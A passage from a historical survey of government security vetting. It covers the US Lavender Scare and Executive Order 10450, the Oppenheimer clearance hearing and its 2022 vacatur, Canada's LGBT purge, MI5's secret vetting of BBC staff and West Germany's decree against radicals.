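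But the argument was not entirely circular. Sex between men was a crime throughout the country in 1950, and many gay employees would have dreaded their families finding out even if their jobs had been safe. A security officer could fairly ask how a married man with a secret male lover would respond to a threat, but he had the same reason to ask about a man with a secret mistress. According to NSA, a group of senior technical staff at the codebreaking agency wrote in November 1952 that "excessively indiscreet heterosexual behavior" could be as great a security risk. Fear of blackmail also could not explain why the government dismissed people who had no government secrets to give away or, later, people who were openly gay.

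### Eisenhower's order and the "security risks"

Eisenhower adopted the committee's conclusions in Executive Order 10450. The order required agencies to consider a list of personal failings that included criminal conduct, "notoriously disgraceful conduct", heavy drinking, drug addiction and "sexual perversion". Loyalty boards had previously had no authority over sexual conduct, which agencies had handled under their ordinary suitability rules. The order made it a matter of national security in every federal department, whatever the job. Many contractors adopted the same approach. The government sent the Hoey report to embassies and foreign intelligence agencies, and allies cited it to support their own exclusions. Canada also carried out a purge.

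The committee had made one recommendation in favor of the accused, a review board for employees dismissed for homosexuality. It had noticed that many of them, unlike employees in loyalty cases, could not appeal to anyone outside their agency. Eisenhower's order instead abolished the Loyalty Review Board.

Truman's boards had counted people they found disloyal. Eisenhower's program counted "security risks", a term that covered a suspected communist, a drunkard and a lesbian typist alike, which made its statistics hard to interpret. During the 1952 campaign Eisenhower had promised to clean house, and voters understood this to mean removing communists. In his State of the Union address of January 1954, he announced that more than 2,200 employees had left the government under the new security standards, but he did not say how many were suspected of disloyalty. He was reluctant to give a breakdown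 when reporters asked for one. According to the National Park Service, the public was left to assume that the administration was removing communists.

In January 1955, after the congressional elections, the *New York Times* published figures that gave a better idea of who these people were. According to Sarbin, they showed more than 600 "security separations" on grounds of "perversion" in sixteen months, some from the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture. It is hard to know whether the White House intended to mislead people or simply welcomed the misunderstanding. Concern for the employees' privacy does not explain the delay, because a breakdown by category would not have identified anyone.

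The label "security risk" was vague, so a gay man who had left his job under it might find that his neighbors took him for a communist. He could correct them only by telling them he was gay.

### How many people lost their jobs

Nobody knows the total. The surviving figures cover different groups and periods, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Who | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian employees who resigned or whom agencies dismissed | January 1947 to October 1950 | 420 | U.S. Senate |
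| Applicants whom the government refused | January 1947 to August 1950 | about 1,700 | U.S. Senate |
| Service members whom the armed forces removed | January 1947 to October 1950 | 4,380 | U.S. Senate |
| "Perversion" cases under Eisenhower's order | 16 months from 1953 | over 600 | Sarbin |
| Historians' estimates for gay workers | late 1940s through the 1960s | 5,000 to tens of thousands | Adkins |
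| Estimate for federal employees, including resignations | the whole Lavender Scare | 7,000 to 10,000 | National Park Service |

The first three rows come from the Hoey committee. Its total of 4,954 cases is close to the lower estimate of 5,000 dismissals only by coincidence. Nearly nine in ten of the committee's cases were military, and the civilian cases included 85 people whom agencies cleared and 69 whose cases were still open.

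No agency kept a running total for the whole period, so the larger numbers are extrapolations from partial records. They vary widely depending on how long the removals are assumed to have continued at the same rate. Six hundred cases in sixteen months is about 450 a year. At that rate, agencies would have removed about 5,000 people in eleven years, or about 10,000 by 1975. The real rate must have varied, and nobody has shown that it stayed close to 450.

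Records of dismissals do not count everyone who was excluded. Many files give a false reason for a resignation, or none. The committee wanted the number of civilians whom the armed services had removed since 1947, but decided that searching the records would cost too much. Federal statistics omit dismissals by private contractors. Even perfect records of dismissals would omit people who never applied for a government job, or who turned down a promotion because it would have meant a closer investigation.

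### Testing the argument

The government's own researchers began to doubt the security argument within a few years, though their employers were reluctant to accept this. In 1957 a Navy board under Captain S. H. Crittenden reviewed how the service dealt with homosexuality and concluded that the idea that homosexuals "necessarily pose a security risk" had persisted "without sound basis in fact" (GAO 1992). According to the longer extracts in Daily Kos' *The Crittenden Report*, the board could find no statistics to prove or disprove that gay people were a greater risk than others who broke moral or criminal codes, and past investigations had turned up a "negligible" number of blackmail cases. At one station, eight enlisted men with Top Secret clearances had been having sex with men, but there was no evidence that any of them had broken security.

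The board still wanted the Navy to discharge "confirmed homosexuals" in all cases. When GAO cited the Crittenden report against the military's ban 35 years later, the Defense Department replied that the report supported the ban. Each was partly right, because the board had rejected the claim that gay sailors were necessarily security risks but supported the policy on other grounds.

In the late 1980s the Defense Department asked its personnel security research center, PERSEREC, to look at the question again. An early draft compared the arguments for excluding gay troops with those that officers had once made against racial integration. McDaniel (1989) examined how gay and heterosexual recruits had adjusted to life before they entered the service, to help judge whether they would be suitable for positions of trust. The department shelved two of the center's reports, which found no justification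 for keeping gay people out of the military. Acting on a tip, Congressman Gerry Studds and his assistant forced their release, and the assistant published them in *Gays in uniform* (Dyer, 1990). The department objected that the researchers had gone beyond their assignment and ignored morale and discipline.

The center's final report, by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, dealt with civilian clearances and had the most direct evidence about espionage. The center had listed 117 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1945, six of whom were known to be gay. Five of the six had volunteered, and a heterosexual friend had recruited the other. Sarbin concluded that none of the six had been a target of blackmail and that their main motives were money and resentment, much like those of the other spies.

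One of the six, Raymond DeChamplain, an Air Force sergeant in Bangkok, had claimed that Soviet agents blackmailed him. He was also deeply in debt, had offered his services four years after first meeting a Soviet agent, and took $3,800 for the documents. Sarbin did not believe him, though a more cautious reader might consider his case doubtful. Two others, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, were NSA analysts who defected to the Soviet Union in 1960. Sarbin thought they were probably motivated in part by anger at how the United States treated homosexuals. If he was right, the exclusion policy contributed to two of the worst defections of the period.

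These numbers cannot show whether gay employees were more or less likely to spy than other people. The government had spent decades keeping them away from secrets, and nobody knows how many had access anyway. The list also contains only spies the authorities identified, so it may omit people who were blackmailed into spying and never caught. But blackmail was the government's main argument for excluding gay employees, and after 45 years it could point to one disputed case among 117.

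Sarbin also found little sign that Soviet intelligence shared the committee's theory. A 1962 KGB training manual recommended looking for people in useful occupations, such as officials, scientists and engineers, and described Americans as likely to respond to money or ideology. It did not single out homosexuals. Soviet officers did sometimes ask about them. A Marine guard who spied at the Moscow embassy said his handler had wanted to know which staff members had secrets to protect, including those who were gay.

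Research also did not support the committee's claim that gay people were emotionally unstable. Herek (1990), in *Gay people and government security clearances*, reviewed the social science research on the main justifications for denying gay applicants clearances or subjecting them to unusually long investigations. He concluded that lesbians and gay men were no more likely than heterosexuals to have a personality disorder or to be psychologically unstable. By July 1991 even the Secretary of Defense had backed away from security as a major reason for the military's ban on gay service members, though he still defended the ban as necessary for good order and discipline.

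### How the exclusion ended

Unlike most people the government dismissed, the astronomer Franklin Kameny fought his dismissal. The Army Map Service fired him in 1957 because police in California had arrested him the year before for consensual contact with another man. He took his case to the Supreme Court and lost in 1961. He then helped found the Mattachine Society of Washington, which organized gay people against the policy, and spent the following decades campaigning and advising others on their cases.

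The decisive ruling was *Norton v. Macy* (1969), brought by Clifford Norton, a budget analyst whom NASA had fired for "immorality". The federal appeals court that heard his case had told Dorothy Bailey nineteen years earlier that only statutes and regulations could protect her job. Norton had such protection, because the government could dismiss him only for reasons connected with the efficiency of the service. Judge David Bazelon held that this required a demonstrable effect on the work. Calling an employee's conduct immoral was not enough, since the idea that federal officials should enforce the majority's morals in private life was "at war with elementary concepts of liberty, privacy, and diversity".

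This nexus test reversed the burden that Eisenhower's order had placed on gay employees. An agency now had to explain how an employee's private life affected his work, and usually it could not. In 1975 the Civil Service Commission announced that agencies could no longer reject applicants or dismiss employees for being gay, and the Foreign Service dropped its own ban two years later.

Agencies continued to refuse security clearances to gay applicants on the ground that they could be blackmailed. Bazelon had accepted that this might in some cases threaten classified information. Someone whom the civil service could no longer reject for being gay could therefore still be barred from any job that required access to secrets. Kameny helped applicants challenge these refusals. AFSA's *Gays in the Foreign Service* reports his view that, after several cases, the government could not refuse a clearance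 for homosexuality alone and had to establish a nexus.

Under Defense Department policy, a gay applicant for an industrial clearance automatically faced an expanded investigation. In 1984 a group of Silicon Valley employees called High Tech Gays sued on behalf of applicants across the country. Judge Thelton Henderson ruled for them in 1987 in *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office*. He found that the policy rested on prejudice and stereotypes, and that courts should examine discrimination against gay people more strictly than ordinary government decisions.

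An appeals court reversed him in 1990. Judge Melvin Brunetti reserved the stricter examination for discrimination by race, sex, national origin and a few similar characteristics, which left the department with much less to prove. The department argued that hostile intelligence services targeted gay people, and the court accepted this as a sufficient reason to investigate them more thoroughly. On that reasoning, an applicant's openness or reliability hardly mattered, because the risk lay in what a foreign spy might believe about her. The evidence for the targeting was mixed. The head of the Defense Investigative Service had said in the same case that foreign services usually began with people who had useful access and then looked for any weakness, including debt, drink and drugs.

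Agencies treated similar people differently. The NSA began to give some gay staff access to highly sensitive intelligence. Julie Dubbs, an openly gay technical illustrator at a research institute, received a Top Secret clearance from the Defense Department, but the CIA denied her access to more restricted material. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled in *Webster v. Doe* that a gay technician dismissed by the CIA could bring constitutional claims. In 1990, the judge in Dubbs's case held that if the CIA had a blanket policy against gay applicants, it would have to justify that policy at trial.

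GAO's *Security Clearances* (March 1995) reported that sexual orientation was no longer a factor in clearance decisions at the eight agencies it had reviewed, although some applicants said that investigators had asked them inappropriate questions. All eight agencies still worried about people who concealed behavior that could expose them to blackmail, but they disagreed on whether this included hiding one's sexuality. In August, Clinton's Executive Order 12968 banned any inference about eligibility for a clearance from sexual orientation alone. Investigators could still ask whether someone was vulnerable to pressure, but they had to judge this from the person's circumstances.

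A separate military ban kept out openly gay troops until 2011, and the government has since barred transgender people from serving. According to the National Archives, parts of Executive Order 10450 remained in force until President Barack Obama repealed the order in January 2017.

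## The Oppenheimer case: a clearance lost over policy advice, 1953 to 2022

Officials also used Executive Order 10450 to reopen the file of J. Robert Oppenheimer. During World War II he ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The AEC then kept him on as a consultant with clearance to see some of the government's most closely held secrets.

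Oppenheimer's advice had made him enemies. In October 1949, weeks after the Americans learned of the first Soviet atomic test, his committee recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. It objected on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. Oppenheimer later argued for small battlefield weapons and air defenses, which angered an Air Force that had staked its budget on long-range bombers. He also argued for telling the public more about the arms race.

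Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the first AEC commissioners, had lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. He also had a personal grievance against Oppenheimer. In 1949 Strauss had warned that foreign countries could use exported radioactive isotopes for military purposes, and Oppenheimer had ridiculed the idea in front of a congressional committee. Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the AEC in the summer of 1953. According to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), Strauss took steps toward a new investigation of Oppenheimer within four days.

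### The charges

In November 1953 William Borden, a former staff director of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account based on memos and letters from the case, quotes an AEC security official who called the letter "a rehash of old stuff". But Eisenhower's staff worried that McCarthy would hear of it. On December 3 Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and classified information. In his diary he compared this to "trying to find a door for a burned-down stable", because he did not expect the order to help much if Oppenheimer really was disloyal.

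On December 21 Strauss showed Oppenheimer a list of charges and raised the possibility of resignation. Oppenheimer had less than a day to decide, and refused. Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, then suspended his clearance and sent him a letter with 24 charges.

Twenty-three of the charges concerned communist and left-wing ties, mostly before 1947. Oppenheimer's wife, brother, sister-in-law and former fiancée had all been communists, and he had given money through the party until 1942. The most serious of these charges concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. In late 1942 or early 1943, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that a chemist they knew, George Eltenton, could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused. He waited until August 1943 to report the approach to Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, and then lied about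 it. He gave Eltenton's name but withheld Chevalier's, and said there had been three approaches to scientists instead of one. He named Chevalier only in December, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, ordered him to.

The last charge alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, and had continued to oppose it after Truman approved the project. It also alleged that he had circulated his committee's reports at Los Alamos to turn senior staff against the project, and had talked other scientists out of joining it. If he had obstructed an approved project, the AEC would have had reason to stop employing him. But the charge also covered the advice he gave before Truman's decision, when giving advice was his job.

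### Strauss and the hearing

Oppenheimer asked for a hearing before a three-member Personnel Security Board. Strauss chose the members, although he would later vote on the final decision as a commissioner. The chairman was Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army. The others were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. Newspapers praised the choice, but the online account of the case concludes that Strauss picked people he thought likely to find against Oppenheimer. *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*, from the historian Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, adds that Gray was passing derogatory information to the AEC's counsel a week before the hearing began.

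That counsel was Roger Robb, a combative trial lawyer whom Strauss had recruited from outside the agency. Before the hearing, Robb spent a week with the board going through the FBI's files on Oppenheimer without the defense present. Robb had received his clearance in eight days. Lloyd Garrison, who led the defense, at first decided not to apply for one. When he applied in late March, Nichols replied that there was no time for the background check, and Garrison never got his clearance.

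Nichols had refused to let the defense see many documents because they were secret, but at the hearing Robb could have the same documents declassified on the spot and confront a witness with them. Oppenheimer had to answer questions about conversations from 1943 without knowing that Robb had the transcripts. Garrison complained that a witness who had merely forgotten something could easily look dishonest.

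The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, at Strauss's request. It had already bugged the office where he went for advice after the December meeting. In the first half of 1954, an FBI liaison officer delivered at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb, according to a 2005 history that the online account quotes. Strauss later thanked the FBI for surveillance that had let the AEC know Oppenheimer's moves in advance. Such eavesdropping could have overturned a conviction in a criminal court, but Oppenheimer's case was before a board.

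The hearing ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954. In some respects it was better than Dorothy Bailey's, since Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could question every witness against him. But the board also read some 3,000 pages of files, about as many pages as the testimony filled, and he could not see the FBI reports among them.

By Physics Today's count, 30 of the 38 witnesses other than the Oppenheimers did not consider Oppenheimer a bad security risk, five did, and nobody asked the other three, and only Borden questioned his loyalty.

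Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the hydrogen bomb, did the most damage. The New York Review of Books traces the hydrogen bomb charges to complaints he had made to the FBI. Shortly before Teller testified, Robb showed him a file of unfavorable material about Oppenheimer. Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but he had often found his actions confusing and wanted to see the country's interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". If the question was wisdom and judgment since 1945, he said, "one would be wiser not to grant clearance". Wisdom about weapons policy is a reason to choose one adviser over another, but it has little to do with whether a person will keep secrets. Teller did not suggest that Oppenheimer had ever failed to keep them.

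Gray had assured witnesses more than thirty times that the AEC would not take the initiative in publishing their testimony, but in June the AEC published all 992 pages. Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who had drafted the charges and then asked to leave the case, wrote in 1977 that a bug had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying that publication would devastate his image. Green thought Strauss published the transcript to bring wavering commissioners into line. The defense had also broken confidentiality by giving the *New York Times* the charges and Oppenheimer's reply on the first day of the hearing.

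### Loyal, discreet and not cleared

The board reported on May 27. All three members found that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen, and Gray and Morgan also credited him with an unusual ability to keep secrets. They nevertheless voted against restoring his clearance, for four reasons:

1. he had shown a serious disregard for the security system;
2. he was susceptible to influence;
3. his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program was "disturbing" enough to raise a doubt about his future work;
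4. he had been less than candid with the board.

On the first point, they were most troubled that he had dined with Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953. Time's *The Atom* quotes their view that it was "not important" to establish whether the two men had discussed anything secret. The security system did not permit someone with his access to have such a friendship.

The third reason is the hardest to defend. Gray and Morgan faulted Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb because he "did not show the enthusiastic support for the program" expected of the government's chief atomic adviser. They rejected the specific allegations, finding that he had not openly opposed the project after Truman's decision, refused to cooperate or urged other scientists to stay away. But other scientists knew that he had been against the bomb, and he never told them he had changed his mind, which may have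 made recruiting harder. The board added that the project would have moved faster if he had supported it enthusiastically "either before or after the determination of national policy". By that standard he was already at fault in 1949, when the government had asked for his opinion and had not yet set a policy.

Gray and Morgan seem to have been uneasy about the result. They wrote that they might have recommended something else if the rules had let them use "mature practical judgment". But they had doubts, and the rules required them to resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

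Evans dissented. The AEC had most of the same information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and Evans thought that Oppenheimer's judgment had improved since then and that he now had fewer politically suspect friends. Evans found "absolutely nothing" in the testimony to show that Oppenheimer had hindered the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that refusing to clear Oppenheimer would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

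The passage on enthusiasm most alarmed the governing council of the American Physical Society, which warned that a scientist who might lose his standing if his advice later became unpopular would be tempted to say what was "politically safe rather than technically valid". The same temptation could arise in any field where a government both vets its experts and asks them for candid advice, as it now does with some AI researchers. About half the scientists at Los Alamos, 494 in all, signed a petition that accepted that the government could choose its advisers but called it "inexcusable" to use the security system to get rid of "a loyal but unwanted consultant".

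### The Commission's different grounds

Nichols and the commissioners then dropped the hydrogen bomb from the stated reasons. In his recommendation of June 12, which the defense did not see until after the decision, Nichols wrote that he had considered the hydrogen bomb testimony only as evidence of whether Oppenheimer told the truth. The Commission refused to hear oral argument. On June 29 it voted 4 to 1 to deny Oppenheimer access to nuclear secrets.

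Strauss, Joseph Campbell and Eugene Zuckert signed the majority opinion, which found that Oppenheimer had "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and had associated with communists far beyond what was prudent (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). They also wrote that neither the Commission nor the Gray board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. That claim is hard to reconcile with the board's remark about enthusiasm "before" the decision.

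The four who voted against him did not all give the same reasons. Zuckert (1954) wrote in *Statement by Commissioner Zuckert* that the combination of facts persuaded him, and that no single one, including the Chevalier lies, would have done so. Thomas Murray, who wrote separately, was the only one to call Oppenheimer disloyal, by which he meant that Oppenheimer had not obeyed the security rules. The board, using the word in its ordinary sense, had unanimously found him loyal.

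Oppenheimer's contract, and the clearance that went with it, would have expired on June 30, about 32 hours after the decision. In March his lawyers had proposed that the AEC restore the clearance and not consult him until the contract expired. Strauss and Nichols refused. Zuckert gave the best argument for deciding anyway. Other agencies relied on the AEC's clearance when they consulted Oppenheimer, and the chairman of a government science committee had just written that his advice would be "of critical importance" in the coming months, so letting the contract lapse would only have postponed the question. That is a fair point, but it also means the decision cut him off from officials who still wanted his advice.

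### The case against him

The AEC could have made a strong case against Oppenheimer without mentioning the hydrogen bomb. In 1943, while he directed the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, he gave a counterintelligence officer a false account of an attempt at espionage. He admitted under oath that it was "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies" and that his refusal to name Chevalier had held up the investigation. When Robb asked why he had lied, he answered, "Because I was an idiot." The majority pointed out that he had committed a crime in 1943 if this confession was true, and perjury in 1954 if it was false. Even Groves, who had chosen him for Los Alamos, testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the 1954 rules.

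The majority listed five more examples of falsehood. In one, Oppenheimer told the board he would never have supported a former student's return to the project if he had known that the man was a communist and had disclosed information. Records from 1943 showed that he had known both. In another, he described his committee as "surprisingly unanimous" against the hydrogen bomb, although Glenn Seaborg, an absent member, had written to him beforehand that he could not bring himself to oppose it.

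The dissenting commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth (1954), called the Chevalier lies inexcusable in his *Dissenting Opinion of Henry de Wolf Smyth*, but pointed out that they were eleven years old and that Oppenheimer had done nothing similar since. He attributed most of the other contradictions to poor memory and a garbled transcript. He could not see why Oppenheimer would have handed Seaborg's letter over to the AEC in his files if he had meant to suppress it. Smyth thought the only real question was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. The government had watched Oppenheimer for most of eleven years, with what Smyth called "enthusiastic amateur help from powerful personal enemies", and had found no sign that he had ever revealed any.

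Oppenheimer's defenders also argued that the AEC had known nearly all of this when it cleared him in August 1947. He had told the FBI in 1946 that his story to Pash was invented. The commissioners, including Strauss, had voted unanimously to clear him. The majority replied that no board had tested the evidence under oath before 1954, and the Paris visit was new.

An honest adjudicator could have refused Oppenheimer a clearance because of his lies, in 1943 or in 1954. Barton Bernstein, a historian of the Cold War, argued in 1990 that it was surprising Oppenheimer had ever held one. But the lies do not explain why the AEC reopened the case when it did. The main changes since 1947 were the President's stricter order, the fear of McCarthy, Oppenheimer's advice on weapons and the position of Lewis Strauss. The advice does not fully explain the case either, because Isidor Rabi had joined in the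 1949 recommendation and was chairing the advisory committee in 1954. Oppenheimer's past made him more vulnerable than Rabi, and his advice gave powerful people a reason to use his past against him.

Later evidence has not supported Borden's claim that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Herken concluded in 2002 that Oppenheimer had been a member of the Communist Party, which he always denied, but did not think he was a spy. Three historians who studied notes from the KGB's archives concluded in 2009 that Soviet intelligence had tried repeatedly to recruit him and failed.

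### What the 2022 order decided

President Lyndon Johnson gave Oppenheimer the AEC's Enrico Fermi Award in 1963, but Oppenheimer died in 1967 without regaining his clearance. Two energy secretaries under Obama declined to reopen the case. On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's work, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules in ways that affected the fairness of the hearing.

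The order vacated the 1954 decision without restoring the clearance or finding that the charges were false. Granholm wrote that the department could not and should not try to decide, seventy years later, whether Oppenheimer ought to have had access, because so much depended on the witnesses' credibility. She went further in her public statement, the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), saying that the evidence of his loyalty had only grown stronger.

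Critics objected to Granholm's order. The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* argued that evidence of his loyalty did not rebut the AEC's finding that he was a security risk. Bernstein complained that Granholm had passed over the evidence that he had been a member of the Communist Party. Both objections concern whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance, which the order did not decide.

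### The effect on scientific advice

In their biography of Oppenheimer, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argued that the case limited what scientists could do in government. Before it, scientists could speak on the purposes of policy as well as on technical questions. Afterward, they knew they would be welcome only as experts on narrow scientific issues, and that anyone who dissented as openly as Oppenheimer could not expect to remain an adviser.

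There is good evidence that the case did immediate harm. Members of the AEC's advisory committee told Strauss that it had caused a very grave morale problem in the laboratories, and some people at Los Alamos reportedly didn't sign the petition because they feared for their careers. The longer-term effect is harder to establish. Historians can show that scientists were angry and afraid, but withheld advice seldom leaves a record, and nobody has measured how much of it there was.

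Some later events also suggest that dissenters did not fall silent. In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House. Its members included Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both testified for Oppenheimer. Bethe later argued for a ban on nuclear tests, which Strauss and Teller opposed. Teller kept his influence in Washington, but many physicists shunned him.

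## Loyalty and security purges in Canada, Britain, West Germany and Turkey

Other governments have misused vetting without an official like Joseph McCarthy or Lewis Strauss pushing them to do it. Canada spent about four decades removing gay men and lesbians from public service. Britain's security service secretly checked people who worked for the BBC, and West Germany screened people applying for public jobs for radical politics. Turkey dismissed tens of thousands of officials after a coup attempt in 2016.

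### Canada's "fruit machine"

Canada's purge began in the 1950s under internal orders rather than a statute. Federal Retirees' *Treasury Board Update* names Cabinet Directives 29 and 35, which covered the public service, and an administrative order of the armed forces. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, investigated suspects and reported to the suspects' departments, which decided what to do.

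The criterion was "character weakness". According to The ArQuives, a Canadian LGBTQ archive, this also covered alcoholism, promiscuity and having children outside marriage, but 90 percent of the campaign focused on homosexuals. Officials argued, as the Americans did, that homosexuals were vulnerable to blackmail, and their evidence was no better. The University of Ottawa's *The Crack Down* describes an official memorandum about a failed attempt to blackmail an employee, who told a supervisor and then resigned. The successful attempts in the same report targeted married men who were having affairs. The official who wrote the memorandum proposed changes to the screening policy but did not suggest looking for adulterers instead of homosexuals.

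In August 1961 senior officials and the RCMP commissioner met Frank Robert Wake, a psychology professor at Carleton University. paNOW's *Audio documentary delves into dark Cold War chapter of Canada's LGBT purge* (2024) recounts that they discussed research that might identify people whose "instability" made them unfit for sensitive posts. The RCMP hoped to detect gay applicants before the government hired them. Wake studied similar research in the United States, then designed a set of tests that became known as the "fruit machine", after a slang insult for gay men. He measured subjects' blood volume, perspiration, eye movements and pupils while they looked at pictures of men and women. Their pupils were supposed to widen involuntarily at a picture they found attractive.

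But pupils also react to lighting, stress, tiredness and a change of picture, as The ArQuives' *What happened on this day in queer history the fruit machine documentary* explains. A heterosexual clerk nervous about the test could therefore look the same to Wake as a gay one. The government spent tens of thousands of dollars on the project and abandoned it at the end of the 1960s. Even a perfect machine would have shown only whom a person was attracted to, and the government had never established a link between that and leaking secrets.

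The purge continued without the machine. Documents released in 1992 showed that the campaign had targeted nearly 9,000 people in the 1950s and 1960s and that hundreds had lost government jobs, according to EBSCO's *Canadian Government Antigay Campaign Is Revealed* (2022). Many had resigned under pressure, so they had no formal decision to appeal. Officials told them not to apply for other jobs requiring a clearance, because they would fail.

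Three former members of the armed forces, Todd Edward Ross, Martine Roy and Alida Satalic, brought a class action. In November 2017, about sixty years after the first people were forced out, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau apologized and the government agreed in principle to settle. The Government of Canada's *LGBT Purge Class Action Final Settlement Agreement*, which the Federal Court approved in June 2018, provides up to $145 million. Of this, $110 million was for individual compensation and $20 million for lawyers and administration, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2017). A separate law let people apply to have their convictions for consensual same-sex acts destroyed.

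### Britain's secret checks on the BBC

Britain introduced positive vetting in the early 1950s, after Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying. Until then, officials had mostly just looked for a person's name in the records of MI5, the domestic security service. Under positive vetting, investigators also asked about the character and private life of anyone who would handle the most sensitive secrets. The Diplomatic Service excluded gay men and lesbians until July 1991, arguing that they could be blackmailed.

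Unlike civil servants, most people at the BBC, the public broadcaster, did not know that the government was vetting them. The checks were a private arrangement between the BBC's managers and MI5, with no basis in statute. A few BBC jobs involved secrets, such as planning broadcasts for wartime, but the vetting went much further. PR Watch's *BBC Archives Reveal Spooks Vetted Staff* reports, from internal papers that the *Sunday Telegraph* obtained, that the vetting at one stage covered 6,300 posts, almost a third of the workforce.

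BBC vetting ran from Room 105 of Broadcasting House in London. After an interviewing board chose a candidate, its chairman sent the name to Brigadier Ronnie Stonham, a retired army officer, who passed it to MI5. Those involved called this "college" or "the formalities". Hollingsworth, in *MI5 and the BBC stamping the Christmas tree files*, writes that MI5 looked the candidate up on a computer that held the names of about a million "subversives". It then sent the BBC its conclusion in writing and never gave reasons. The words "security risk" alone often kept a candidate out for good, and the BBC advised interviewing boards not to ask questions.

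The Observer, which exposed the system, reported that MI5 also watched existing BBC staff whom it considered "media subversives", including directors, film editors and actors. The BBC stamped their personnel files with a symbol that looked like a Christmas tree to show that Room 105 held a second, secret file. Most of these secret files contained supposed security information collected by local police, and some held only intimate personal details.

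Two former BBC executives later told The Observer that Stephen Peet, a documentary director, lost the chance of a staff job in 1965 because of MI5. Peet and the others the newspaper identified had not known they were on a blacklist, so they could not correct evidence that the newspaper described as often untrue or fanciful. Dorothy Bailey knew she had been accused, though she never learned by whom, whereas a BBC producer turned down for promotion could easily have concluded that the other candidate was better.

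The BBC tried to keep its vetting secret. Because an industrial tribunal could demand an employee's personnel file, managers secretly removed the warning against promotion before a case was heard, according to the BBC's *The vetting files*. They also agreed to say, falsely, that another stamp referred to routine matters such as pensions and next of kin. In March 1985 an internal memo recommended, "keep head down and stonewall all questions."

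The Observer published its story on August 18, 1985. In October a minister told the House of Lords that the BBC alone decided whom to appoint and that no outside agency had a veto (Hansard, 1985). This was formally correct, since an executive who pressed hard enough could get MI5's advice overruled. But personnel officers who receive a warning without reasons cannot judge it, and they take a risk if they ignore it. Neither organization had to defend the decision, because MI5 could say that it only gave advice and the BBC could say that it had acted on expert advice.

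The BBC wound down the vetting between 1990 and 1994. The last man in charge of Room 105 was told to "shred it all", which took him and three colleagues two days, according to the London Review of Books' *Stuck on the Flypaper*. Nobody can now count the people the BBC turned away, and the shredding destroyed the evidence they would have needed for a claim. The only surviving file is that of Guy Burgess, a former BBC producer who spied for the Soviet Union, and it lacks the Christmas tree symbol that the BBC used to mark security risks.

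### West Germany's decree against radicals

West Germany screened people openly and had a more serious argument for screening them. The Nazis had used the freedoms of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, to destroy it. The founders of the Federal Republic therefore wanted a "democracy capable of defending itself", which could act against its enemies before they were strong enough to take power. German law already required civil servants to uphold the constitutional order. In the late 1960s and early 1970s many students joined communist groups, and politicians worried about these students becoming teachers and officials.

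On January 28, 1972, Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the states, or Länder, adopted a resolution on how to apply existing law, which became known as the *Radikalenerlass*, or decree against radicals. Under the resolution, membership in an organization hostile to the constitution would normally raise a conflict of loyalty, and the employing authority would decide each case. In practice, authorities sent applicants' names to the domestic intelligence service, the Office for the Protection of the Constitution, for a routine inquiry called the *Regelanfrage*.

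The best-known figure for such inquiries by the authorities is 3.5 million. Hilges and Schnorr (2020), in *Verfassungsfeinde im Land?*, treat this as an upper estimate for 1972 to 1987 and cite another of about one million. The lower estimate dates from 1979, so it leaves out the later years. According to opposition members of parliament, the government told the International Labour Organization that there had been 11,000 proceedings, 2,200 disciplinary cases, 1,250 rejected applicants and 265 dismissals. Their questions are printed in the federal government's reply of January 2022, *Aufarbeitung und Entschädigung für erlittenes Unrecht durch den sogenannten Radikalenerlass*. The government answered that it had no statistics for the federal administration and that some of the records no longer existed.

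If these figures are roughly right, the authorities rejected or dismissed one person for every 2,300 inquiries on the higher estimate, or one for every 660 on the lower. As with Truman's program, the low rate does not prove that officials were careful, and it does not measure the effect on everyone else. Hilges and Schnorr describe an atmosphere of mutual suspicion and fear in which a whole generation of young people came under general suspicion.

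Christian Democrats, who governed most of the south, applied the decree more strictly than the Social Democrats and Liberals did in the north. The southwestern state of Baden-Württemberg checked trainee teachers and even university research assistants, and made more than 200,000 inquiries in the first few years. It turned away or dismissed a few hundred people. Some left-wingers who challenged such decisions in court faced officials who had been committed Nazis.

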